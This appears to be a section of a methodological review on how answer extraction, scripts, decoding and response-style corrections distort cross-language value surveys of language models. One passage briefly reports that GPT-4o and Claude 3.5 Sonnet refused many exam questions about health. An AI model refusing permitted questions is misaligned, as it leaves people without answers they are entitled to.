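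## Whether answers are read the same way in every language and script

After collecting a model's output, researchers must record which option the model chose. This step, answer extraction, can fail more often in one language than in another. It can also lose or misread some options more than others, which creates a difference between languages that is not in the model's answers.

### Four ways to record an answer

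A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the options run from "A" (strongly agree) to "E" (strongly disagree), for example, a model answering freely might write "I mostly agree, so B".

| Method | What happens | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
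| First-token method | The program compares the probabilities of "A" to "E" as the next token and ignores the more probable "I" | The most probable letter, which may not be "B" |
| Forced choice | The software lets the model write only one of the five letters | The letter the model writes, which may not be "B" |
| Pattern matching | The model writes freely and the program searches the text for a letter or label | "B", if the search rule fits the reply |
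| Second model as reader | Another model reads the whole reply and names the option | "B", if it understands the reply |

A search rule that works in one language can fail in another. The Czech for "I agree", "souhlasím", is part of "nesouhlasím", which means "I disagree". A program that looks for the agreeing phrase first would record Czech disagreement as agreement, and the model would seem to acquiesce in Czech. The same program would read German replies correctly, because "stimme zu" is not part of "stimme nicht zu". Searching for the longer labels first avoids this error. Single-letter labels carry a similar risk, because "A" can also be the first word of a sentence, as an article in English or as "and" in Czech.

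### Spaces, symbols and the first token

Prompts for the first-token method often end with "Answer:". Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and a different one for "D" with a space in front. The program should look for the letter with its space if the prompt stops at the colon, and for the letter alone if the prompt already ends with a space.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two conventions in 15 open-weight models. On the main set of knowledge questions, every model was more accurate when the program read the letter with its space, by up to 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference on other sets was 11.7 points, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The choice also changed which model ranked first on the main set.

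On questions with correct answers, the effect differed by language. For a small Llama model, reading the letter with its space raised accuracy by 2.3 points in German and 4.3 in Chinese, which cut the German lead over Chinese from 5.3 points to 3.3. Numbered options gave identical results under both conventions, because the Llama tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) makes the space and the digit separate tokens. In Labat and colleagues' opinion questions, a space or line break at the end of the prompt hardly mattered.

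Reading only the first token of an answer may not distinguish labels that begin alike. The German "stimme voll und ganz zu" and "stimme überhaupt nicht zu" are opposite ends of a scale, but both start with "stimme". The French "tout à fait d'accord" and "pas du tout d'accord" differ at the first word.

Non-Latin symbols can cause the same problem, because a tokenizer may break an uncommon character into several pieces, and neighbouring letters of an alphabet can share the first piece. Whole words can be split too. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked the tokenizers of ten open-weight models. "True" and "False" were single tokens in all ten, but in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the two translated words took several tokens in eight or more of the models. The researchers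 therefore kept the English words in every language, since the first token would have covered only the beginning of a translated word.

### First tokens against written answers

The first-token method dates from a time when models were bad at following instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models such as GPT-3 often continued a survey question with text that researchers couldn't interpret as an answer, so they ranked the probabilities of the options instead. Instruction-tuned models can write an answer, which may differ from the option with the highest first-token probability.

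Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first-token answer differed from its written one. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 questions from American opinion surveys, each in ten random option orders. The two answers differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but the first-token method can assign an option even when the written reply is a refusal.

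An example in the prompt could skew a model's first-token answers towards the option it showed. When the prompt included a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token answer was "C" about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under a strict instruction without an example. Its written answers were more evenly spread.

Those models are now obsolete, but the first-token method still does badly in a newer and much larger comparison. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, producing 32 million simulated answers. The models predicted how real people had answered four political surveys, two in English and two in German. They presented the options in four ways, with or without letters and in the original or reversed order, and measured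 how closely the answers agreed across the four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, with only valid options allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Forced choice | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, then classified by the same model | 0.54 | 0.76 |

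Forced choice also predicted people's votes better than the first-token method. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the gain was 0.15 in the American election survey and 0.22 and 0.24 in the German ones. The German gains may be larger for reasons other than language, since the German questions had nine or ten options and the American one had three. On questions with a five-point scale, which are more like those in a value survey, the gain was only 0.015 and not significant.

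Requiring a model to write its answer can lower its score. *Macaron* (2026), a test of reasoning about different cultures, compares scores based on option probabilities with scores based on written answers, in English and in local languages. Most differences were small, and each method scored higher in some cases. But the accuracy of a small Llama 3.1 model on English multiple-choice questions fell from 54 to 39 per cent when it had to write its answer, probably because it often broke the required format.

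Forced choice and classified free answers are now the safer methods for instruction-tuned models. The first-token method remains useful for base models. It is hard to apply to many commercial models because their providers may return probabilities for only the 20 or so most likely tokens, which leaves some answer options without a value.

### Letters and digits in local scripts

The Latin "A", the Cyrillic "А" and the Greek "Α" look the same, but computers store them as three different characters. A program that accepts only the Latin letter would discard the other two.

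Models do switch alphabets in this way. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, had GPT-4o translate a 30-question physics test into 53 languages and then answer each version. In 15 languages the model replaced some of the Latin option letters with local ones, and it did so inconsistently. These are six of them:

| Language | Questions with local option letters | Answers in local letters |
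|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 2 | 30 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 30 |
| Arabic | 20 | 30 |
| Greek | 22 | 26 |
| Persian | 4 | 20 |
| Thai | 9 | 2 |

The instructions explain part of this pattern. The English prompt asked for a single letter and gave "B" as an example. In seven languages, including Bulgarian, the translated prompt used a local letter as the example, and the model followed it. Where the example stayed Latin, as in Thai, local letters became rarer. The model evidently understood the questions, since it correctly answered 98 per cent of those that did not depend on a picture. A program that accepted only Latin letters would have given it a score of zero on the Bulgarian test.

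Converting the letters afterwards can introduce errors. In Hindi and Marathi, GPT-4o sometimes used "क" for "A", because it comes first in the alphabet, and sometimes for "C", because it sounds like the "c" in "cut". On a five-point agreement scale, the same letter could therefore mean "strongly agree" or "neutral". The Cyrillic "В" is the third letter of the Bulgarian alphabet but looks like the Latin "B", so a program that matched letters by appearance would turn neutral answers into agreement.

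In Greek, such an error could look like a response style. The first, second and fifth capital letters look like the Latin "A", "B" and "E", but the third and fourth, "Γ" and "Δ", do not resemble any Latin letter. A program that converted only the look-alikes would lose every "neutral" (Γ) and "disagree" (Δ) answer. The model would appear to avoid the midpoint and to agree readily in Greek.

Numbering the options avoids some of these problems, but digits also vary between scripts. A search for the digits 1 to 5 misses the Arabic "٤", which means 4, and the Bengali 4, "৪", looks like an 8 to an English reader. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested whether models can handle numbers in 20 scripts besides the standard digits used in English. Averaged over the scripts, four large models showed these levels of accuracy:

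| Model | Naming the script | Converting to standard digits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 77% |

Arithmetic was far harder. When the researchers wrote the same sums in other scripts, accuracy fell by about 66 to 87 per cent on average. Models made more errors in scripts where each digit took more tokens. Telling the models which standard digit each local digit stood for helped more than any other change to the prompt.

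A survey respondent only has to recognise a number, so the conversion results are more relevant. All four models converted every Devanagari, Bengali and Thai number correctly, but Llama converted none of the Myanmar numbers, and Claude converted only 67 per cent of those in Perso-Arabic digits. Most of the smaller models Reddy and colleagues tried scored close to zero on most scripts. A survey of a small model should therefore use standard digits in every language, but the scoring program should also accept local digits in case the model answers in them.

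### A second model as the reader

A model that reads whole replies can handle letters in local scripts, long explanations and refusals, but researchers need to check it in every language. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of reading their models' English replies, simple text matching identified the chosen option correctly 55 per cent of the time. A small Mistral model given no examples was right 35 per cent of the time, rising to 99 per cent after training on 1,000 hand-labelled replies.

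A model used to read survey answers can hide a difference between languages if no one checks its readings. Yeom and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice knowledge questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. When they matched the chosen letter against the correct one, accuracy was 19.8 points higher in English than in Hindi. With a second model as judge, the gap would have been 3.8 points. In a sample that people also reviewed, the judge marked 66 per cent of replies as correct, while the reviewers marked 38 per cent as correct. Deciding whether an answer is right is harder than identifying which option a reply supports, so a model that reads answers in a value survey may do better.

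In other cases the second model interprets replies more accurately than a fixed rule. Huang and colleagues used both methods to interpret the same replies to their moral questions in six languages. Each reply was a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". The rule used only that word, while the second model used the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative questions, such as "Do you not agree with what he did?"

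The rule counted "yes" as agreement, but a Japanese speaker can answer a negative question with "hai" (yes) to mean that they don't agree. English speakers use both "yes" and "no" to mean this. When other models re-examined the conflicting replies to negative questions, they agreed with the whole-sentence reading in 93 to 96 per cent of cases. For plain questions they did so only about half the time, so some of those few conflicts came from errors in the whole-sentence reading. In a yes/no questionnaire with negated items, a fixed rule could make differences in how models use "yes" look like differences in acquiescence.

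### Missing answers and refusals by language

Two large studies differ on how much the rate of unusable answers varies between languages. In *Kaleidoscope*, Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages. Replies without a valid option were most common in languages with non-Latin scripts or little training text. Pangea, a small model, gave no usable answer to 452 questions in Telugu, 160 in Persian and 130 in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues found only small gaps between languages in 345,600 answers. The share without a recognisable option was 1.5 per cent overall and ranged from 0.9 to 2.3 per cent across question languages.

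| | Salazar and colleagues | Yeom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 models that read text and images | Ten text models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Questions | Exams in 18 languages, 55% needing an image | Text-only questions in six languages |
| Required reply | A letter inside special tags after reasoning, or in a fixed data format | A letter first, then a short explanation |
| Highest failure rate of any model | 7.4% | 4.2% |

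The images account for much of the difference. Pangea gave no usable answer to 13.5 per cent of the questions with images but to only 0.03 per cent of those without. All 1,000 Telugu questions had images, compared with half of the Persian ones. But images cannot explain all of the difference, because Pangea failed on 45 per cent of the Telugu image questions and at most 16 per cent of the Persian ones, assuming all its Persian failures were on questions with images.

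Failure rates also varied by model. In the exam study, the largest Qwen model failed on 0.02 per cent of questions across all the languages, while GPT-4o failed on 6.5 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had many failures in English, mainly because they refused questions about health, so failures are not always concentrated in the languages a model knows least well.

Extraction rules also had a large effect. Yeom and colleagues' program looked for a letter followed by punctuation, such as "B)", and if it found none, accepted a letter alone on the first line. Without the second rule, 5.9 per cent of answers would have been missing instead of 1.5 per cent. Output limits can also remove answers. One Qwen model initially reasoned for so long that two-thirds of its replies reached the 256-token limit before it had finished, so the researchers reran it with reasoning switched off.

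Value surveys consist of text, so losses from formatting may be as small as Yeom and colleagues found. Refusals are a greater concern, because models decline opinion questions more readily than most exam questions. Neither study measured refusals of opinion questions by language. The closest evidence comes from Aldahlawi and colleagues, who found that neutral replies, many of them probably refusals, were least common in Arabic.

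Researchers can drop refusals, count them as neutral or report them separately. If a model refuses more often in one language, counting refusals as neutral will make the model appear to choose the midpoint more often in that language, and dropping them may bias the remaining answers.

### How lost answers change the result

Suppose a model agrees with a statement 60 per cent of the time and is neutral 40 per cent of the time in both language X and language Y. Its neutral replies in Y tend to be long and hedged, and the program that reads the answers fails to find an option in half of them.

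| Language | Agree | Neutral | Lost | Recorded agreement | Recorded average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 3.60 |
| Y | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 3.75 |

The model now seems to agree more in Y and to choose the midpoint less, although its answers were the same. If the program had lost a fifth of the "agree" replies and a fifth of the neutral ones, recorded agreement would still be 60 per cent, because lost replies distort the result only when some options lose a larger share than others.

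Equal rates of missing answers do not guarantee a fair comparison. If the program also lost 20 replies in X, all of them "agree", recorded agreement there would be 40 ÷ 80 = 50 per cent. The two languages would then differ by 25 points, even though each was missing 20 answers.

The recorded percentage can never be wrong by more points than the percentage of answers that are missing. In Y, the true level of agreement must lie between 60 per cent, if none of the 20 lost replies was "agree", and 80 per cent, if all of them were. A loss of 2.3 per cent, the highest for any question language in Yeom and colleagues' study, could move a result by at most 2.3 points. With losses like Pangea's in Telugu, the error could be as large as 45 points. Reading a sample of the lost replies in each language would narrow the range of possible error.

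### Direct answers, reasoning and sampling

Even a correctly read answer depends on how the model produced it. The Mistral model whose results changed so much with reasoning and decoding was one of four that Libovický compared. The table gives the mean squared differences from the American averages for all four, where lower means a closer match.

| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampling | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampling |
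|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought the models closer to the American averages in all eight comparisons. Averaging alone explains some of this. Greedy decoding gives one whole-number answer per question, while sampling gives an average over many conversations, which is less likely to be far from a population average.

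Reasoning had no consistent effect. Under sampling, it brought three models closer to the American averages but moved EuroLLM further away. Under greedy decoding, it helped Llama and EuroLLM but made Mistral and Qwen much worse. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling and drawing at least 100 samples for stable averages. Most of the earlier studies Libovický reviewed used far fewer.

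Greedy decoding can also exaggerate or hide differences between languages. Suppose a model giving direct scores on a five-point scale answers 4 in 55 per cent of samples when prompted in German and in 45 per cent when prompted in Czech, and answers 3 in the rest. The sampled averages are 3.55 and 3.45, a difference of 0.1. Greedy decoding would record 4 in German and 3 in Czech, a difference of one point. If the model instead answered 4 in 95 per cent of German samples and 55 per cent of Czech ones, greedy decoding would record 4 in both languages and show no difference.

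Libovický's comparison of languages changed with the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, Qwen's direct answers were further from a country's averages in that country's own language (a correlation of 0.46 between using the language and distance from the averages), but under sampling they were closer (−0.26). Both correlations are imprecise because they cover only three languages and four Western countries.

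## Ways to separate response style from values

Even a correctly read answer can reflect both an opinion and a habit of using the scale in a particular way. Survey researchers have designed several ways to separate the two in people, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for a language model.

### Balanced items

If half the statements are reverse-keyed, a habit of agreeing raises the answers to both halves, and the formulas given earlier can separate that habit from the attitude. This method fails when a model misreads the reverse-keyed statements, as some of the Lithuanian decision models seem to have done. It also doesn't correct for extreme or midpoint responding.

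*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a test that gave models each World Values Survey question in 6 to 20 paraphrases. The models sometimes gave different distributions of answers depending on whether the question contained a negation, whether "God" was capitalized, or whether "organisation" had a British or an American spelling. Averaging over paraphrases reduces the influence of any single wording, but it doesn't correct for acquiescence if agreeing expresses the same view in every paraphrase.

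To test separately for misreading, researchers can tell the model that someone agrees with a statement and ask whether that person approves more or less of, say, mothers working. The model doesn't have to agree with anything, so a wrong answer is better evidence of misreading than of acquiescence.

Another option is to put both positions in the item. Harzing and colleagues describe Globe, an international management study in which respondents answered some items by rating people in a society as generally "tough" or "tender". Neither end of such a scale means agreement, but words that are opposites in one language may not be opposites in another.

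### Centring answers on the respondent's own mean

Many value questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so researchers often correct the answers afterwards by centring them:

centred answer = answer − the respondent's mean over all items

For a model, the "respondent" is usually the model in one prompt language. In this invented example, a model answers portraits of four values in three languages, on a six-point scale where 6 means "very much like me":

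| Value | X | Y | Z | X, centred | Y, centred | Z, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tradition | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Achievement | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Universalism | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model has the same values in X and Y but adds half a point to every answer in X. Centring removes the half point, and the two languages correctly get the same scores. If the model instead attaches half a point more importance to all four values in X, the raw answers are the same as in the first case, so centring removes a real difference. A researcher can't tell from the table which case applies.

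Centring creates a further problem in language Z, where the model differs from Y only on tradition, by 0.8 points. After centring, the difference on tradition is 0.6, and each of the other three values appears less important to the model by 0.2 points. Centred scores must add up to zero, so raising one lowers the others. A conference presentation, *Controlling for culture-specific response bias using ipsatization and response style indicators* (2015), describes this "fixed pie" problem. It also discusses whether researchers should take the mean over one set of items, such as the Schwartz values, or over the whole questionnaire. A mean over many unrelated topics is safer, because a strong opinion on one topic changes it less.

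Centring works much better with reverse-keyed items. Suppose all the statements measure one attitude and a share p of them are forward-keyed. From the earlier equation for attitude and bias, the mean of the unflipped answers is:

mean = m + bias + (2p − 1) × (attitude − m)

Subtracting this from the mean of the forward-keyed answers gives:

centred forward mean = 2 × (1 − p) × (attitude − m)

The bias disappears whatever share of the statements (p) is forward-keyed, but the share affects how much of the attitude remains. The whole attitude, measured from the midpoint, remains when the set is balanced (p = 0.5), half remains when three-quarters of the statements are forward-keyed, and none remains when all of them are.

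Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, reviewed three decades of cross-cultural research and found that adjustments of this kind became more common in the 1990s. Some adjust for the mean, some for the standard deviation and some for both, calculated for the individual, the group or the culture. Harzing and colleagues report that Fischer objects to making such adjustments routinely, because a difference in means may be meaningful and researchers need a strong theoretical reason to treat it as bias.

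Response style is hard to separate from values because nobody can observe the true level of an attitude, as Fischer and Milfont (2010) point out in *Standardization in psychological research*. But they also show that leaving the data unadjusted has risks. In their example, people who laugh more cry less within each of two groups, but one group gives higher answers to every question. Pooling the groups may hide or reverse the relationship between laughing and crying. Pooling a model's answers across languages could have the same effect.

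The abstract of *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* is more critical of centring, warning that it can misrepresent a variable's range and create spurious relationships with other variables. It recommends opposite items instead. The algebra above supports that recommendation, provided the respondent understands both items.

Some researchers also divide each centred answer by the respondent's own standard deviation, which removes differences in how widely people spread their answers. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this as a check when analysing people's ratings of music. Because the procedure removes differences in level and spread, the researchers looked only at whether the pattern of ratings differed between groups. They also had to exclude one participant who gave the same rating throughout,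 because dividing by a standard deviation of zero is impossible. Five of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models likewise gave the same answer to every personality item. If a model's answers vary only slightly, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies random noise.

Centring is therefore suited to finding which values rank highest in a model's answers in each language, but it cannot show whether those answers are more religious or more traditional overall in one language than in another.

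### Ranking and forced choice

Ranking removes the scale, so respondents can't agree with everything or choose the midpoint. Harzing and colleagues compared rating and ranking in 16 countries, using ratings from 1,965 undergraduates and both ratings and rankings from 1,714 business students. In one of the ranking tasks, a superior makes a technical mistake in front of clients, and the respondent picks the best three of seven reactions, from a polite correction to doing nothing.

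The researchers also tested a milder remedy, a scale with more points:

| | Five-point scale | Seven-point scale | Change in differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle answers | 21.2% | 13.2% | −69% |
| End-point answers | 28.2% | 23.2% | −43% |
| Agreement minus disagreement | 57.6% | 56.9% | not reported |

The last column gives the fall in the F-value. The longer scale reduced midpoint and extreme responding but had almost no effect on acquiescence. Midpoint responding fell partly because the midpoint is one option in seven instead of one in five. Different samples also answered the two scales, some years apart.

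Harzing and colleagues then grouped countries by the similarity of their answers, adding four countries to the 16. In the rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada, and the four English-speaking Western countries formed a tight cluster. In the ratings, the United States was closest to Malaysia. The researchers take this as a sign that the ratings grouped countries by response style rather than culture. This is plausible, but the rankings dealt with management problems and the ratings with what people want from a job, and countries that are similar on one may differ on the other.

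Rankings protected less well against the effect of language than Harzing's later summary suggests. Answering in English instead of the native language reduced the average measure of country differences by 31 per cent for rankings and 32 per cent for seven-point ratings. Fewer of the ranked items were affected, however, with a significant reduction for 25 per cent of the ranked solutions compared with 69 per cent of the rated items. These figures come from different statistical tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

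Ranks, like centred scores, add up to the same total for every respondent, so they can show that a respondent puts security above tradition but not whether either matters much to them.

Forced choice reintroduces option-order effects in language models. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two responses to a situation, presented in both orders. Order significantly affected the choices in all 18 model configurations with enough usable data. Ten favoured the first position and eight the second, and the strongest preference moved choices about 16 percentage points from an even split. Researchers therefore need to counterbalance option order in forced-choice surveys too.

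Didenko and colleagues, who present the *GYROval* benchmark, review the dispute about how forced choice affects models' answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answers were close to random after adjusting for the order of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural differences without fixed options, which suggests that forced choice hides them. Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. In a spot check of an earlier benchmark, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. Forced choice may therefore create a preference that a model would not otherwise express.

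Another 2026 paper, which shares the title *Mind the Gap* with the one on first tokens, supports this last possibility. When models could answer that a choice depended on the circumstances or that both options were equal, many often did. How well their stated values matched their choices depended heavily on where the researchers allowed such answers.

Option order can still affect scores in *GYROval*. It had 20 models choose between two courses of action and scored each model by the share of its choices that fell on one side, such as the secular one. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed after a pilot found no substantial order effects, though they have no record of how large the pilot was. In the 141 items they could classify, the counted option came second 129 times. A model with no opinion that chose the second option 55 per cent of the time, the average preference in Huang and colleagues'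 moral stories, would score 0.54 on these items instead of 0.50.

Eleven models also answered in Russian, and their ranking stayed much the same. This is not clear evidence of stable values, because a constant preference for one position would also help keep the ranking stable across languages.

### A respondent who always picks the middle

Many studies score a model by how closely its answers match people's. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, did this for ten commercial models and 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. For each question, they calculated:

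alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

The final score is the average over the questions. To see how much of it depends on response style, the researchers added an artificial respondent that always picks the middle of the scale. It has no opinions, so any difference in its alignment with two groups of people comes from how close to the middle they answer. With an invented pair of people and a five-point scale, the calculation looks like this:

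| | Answers to four questions | Average answer | Alignment with the midpoint respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| Person B | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 − 1 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

Both people lean the same way on every question, but B appears much better aligned because B avoids the end points. In the real data, the midpoint respondent also scored higher with some social groups than with others. Wightman and colleagues conclude that these differences could contribute to some groups' scores. The differences did not explain the main results, such as the models' closer match with richer and more educated people.

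The effect should be largest for models that favour the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues identify Mistral Large and a Claude Opus model as doing so (the main text gives the Opus version as 4.7, the appendix as 4.6). These models had the highest overall alignment scores, between 0.70 and 0.75, while the GPT and DeepSeek models scored about 0.6. Some of that difference may arise because a middle answer is never far from any respondent's answer.

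Researchers can compare a model with a baseline respondent, such as one that always picks the midpoint, to detect a response-style problem, but the comparison doesn't correct the problem and covers only the habit that the baseline imitates. Researchers comparing languages could add baselines that always agree or always pick the first option. If a model answering in Polish matches Polish survey answers no better than the midpoint baseline does, the match is weak evidence that the model expresses Polish values.

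### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and a few invented people, as in the study of conscientiousness across 20 countries. The ratings of the invented people show how each respondent uses the scale.

A value survey of a model could describe Anna, who visits her ill mother once a month, and Maria, who has given up her job to care for hers. The model rates how strongly each puts family first, then gives its own position on the same scale:

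| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 2 |
| Maria | 5 | 4 |
| The model's own position | 4 | 3 |
| Own position relative to the vignettes | Between Anna and Maria | Between Anna and Maria |

The raw answers differ by a point, but the model's position relative to Anna and Maria is the same. If the model had rated its own position as 4 in both languages, it would be level with Maria in Y and below her in X, which would suggest a real difference. Unlike centring, vignettes can therefore preserve a difference in overall level. They can also correct for extreme responding, because only the order of the ratings matters.

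The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the invented people, and that the descriptions mean the same in every language. The first assumption is doubtful for models, because developers train them in how to present themselves, which may affect a self-rating without affecting a rating of Maria. The models Eriksson and colleagues tested spread their ratings of everyday behaviour more widely than people did, whereas most models in the Lithuanian audits almost never used the end points when answering as an employee. The models, scales and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that how a model uses a scale in one task may not carry over to another.

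No study appears to have used anchoring vignettes to correct a model's answers across languages. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model answers in free text and the text is compared with a reference statement for each point on the scale. Reference statements describing everyday behaviour worked much better than formal survey phrases. However, the researcher fixes what each point means, so the method bypasses the model's use of the scale instead of measuring it.

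### Questionnaire scores and free answers

A questionnaire corrected for response style can still be a poor guide to what a model writes elsewhere. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models on 104 real requests for advice or opinion, each with five possible replies. An earlier study of 681 people had linked many of these replies to particular values. The researchers used the probability that each model assigned to each reply to rank the model's ten Schwartz values, then compared this ranking with the one from the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

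Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate responses to a situation one at a time, choose between pairs of them, and write their own answer. Software then estimated which values each answer expressed. The table gives the typical correlation between two rankings of the ten values for the same model.

| Comparison | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 | Song and colleagues |
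| 40-item questionnaire and probability of replies | 0.31 | Song and colleagues |
| Ratings and choices, same situations | 0.73 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| Ratings and free answers, same situations | 0.43 | Chetvergov and colleagues |
| 40-item questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | Chetvergov and colleagues |

The last figure covers only 14 configurations, and the questionnaire and the situations cover different topics. The 0.43 figure is a fairer estimate because the situations are the same, but it depends on the software used to identify values in the answers. One program found no values in nearly half of the texts, while another found several in almost every one. None of the configurations met the researchers' own standard for concluding that ratings and free answers express the same values.

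Acquiescence cannot explain these weak correlations, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves the ranking of values unchanged. Song and colleagues suggest that models detect what a questionnaire item is meant to measure and answer accordingly. When the researchers rewrote personality items to make the trait being measured less obvious, answers to items on the same trait became much less consistent. The change was smaller for value items and not significant.

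People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the replies they identified with, so the replies have at least some relation to the values. However, the study tested the probabilities of prepared replies, and a model writing freely might produce different ones.

Song and colleagues also told the models to answer as, for example, an older person or a left-wing voter. On the 40-item questionnaire, the models' values shifted in roughly the same direction as those of the corresponding groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When values were measured from the probabilities of replies, the similarity was −0.03. If country cues work the same way, a model told to answer as an Egyptian may resemble Egyptians in its questionnaire answers but not in the advice it gives.

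Both studies used English, so they provide no evidence on whether free answers would show smaller or larger differences between languages.

### A design that could decide between the three views

The following experiment would test the three views together. It uses 40 pairs of opposite statements, with each statement rated on a five-point agreement scale. Twenty pairs concern values such as family duty, religion and work. The other 20 cover unrelated subjects and are used only to measure response styles, so that strong opinions on the values do not count as extreme responding.

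| Factor | Versions | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 12, including Japanese, Arabic, Polish, German and Portuguese | The views disagree about what a change of language does. |
| Country cue | None, Japan, Poland, Brazil or Egypt, each in all 12 languages | It separates the effect of a language from what the model knows about a country. |
| Keying | Each statement and its opposite | It separates agreeing from holding the opinion. |
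| Option order | Five rotations of the scale and five of its reverse | It balances position and letter preferences, and separates midpoint responding from a preference for the third line. |
| Endpoint labels | Two acceptable wordings in each language, one more familiar than the other | It shows how much of a gap depends on the translator's choice. |

This gives 80 × 10 × 2 = 1,600 prompts for each combination of language and cue, and 96,000 for each model. By comparison, Labat and colleagues used 24 questions in 5,760 versions each, for a total of 138,240 prompts. The experiment should include at least six models from different developers, with the same sampling settings and method of reading answers throughout. A separate comprehension question for every statement would show which reverse-keyed items the models misread.

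Researchers should give the same questionnaire to several hundred native speakers of each language, randomizing the order and labels. Published indices of response style are a poor substitute, because human response styles change with the format. For a language such as Arabic or Portuguese, they should sample two countries, since speakers of the same language in different countries can use scales differently.

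With these data, the researchers can rank the 12 languages by acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding, and compare each model's rankings with the human ones. A rank correlation over 12 languages has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With six languages, it would have to reach almost 0.9, so the researchers could easily miss a real resemblance.

| Result | If models copy human styles | If styles come from the model and the questionnaire | If languages draw out different values |
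|---|---|---|---|
| Languages ranked by style index, no country cue | The ranking matches people's in nearly every model and with both labels | The ranking differs between models or changes with the labels | No prediction |
| Attitudes on the value statements, corrected for directional bias | The same in every language, except that some languages pull all of them towards or away from the midpoint | The same as under copying | They differ on particular topics, whichever labels the researchers use |
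| The same country named in two languages | The difference in style remains | The difference in style depends on the model | The difference in values shrinks, because both prompts concern the same people |

The first two views both predict that style will vary between languages, so only a comparison with the human indices can show whether the variation resembles that among people. Keying separates both views from the third. Once researchers have used it to remove directional bias, midpoint responding can make an attitude look weaker, but it cannot turn approval into disapproval. The clearest evidence for different values would therefore be a topic on which a model's answers express approval in one language and disapproval in another. The stronger form of the third view also requires these differences to match those between the human samples.

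Each view could be right about part of the gap. A model might have response styles unlike any population's and still express different attitudes to religion in Arabic and German.

Differences in translation are the one alternative explanation that the five factors would not rule out. If the Polish version of a statement is harsher than the German one, the model may reject it more often in Polish, and Polish respondents may reject it more often than German ones, without any difference in values. A second, independent translation of the statements would reveal this, but it would double the number of prompts to 192,000 for each model.
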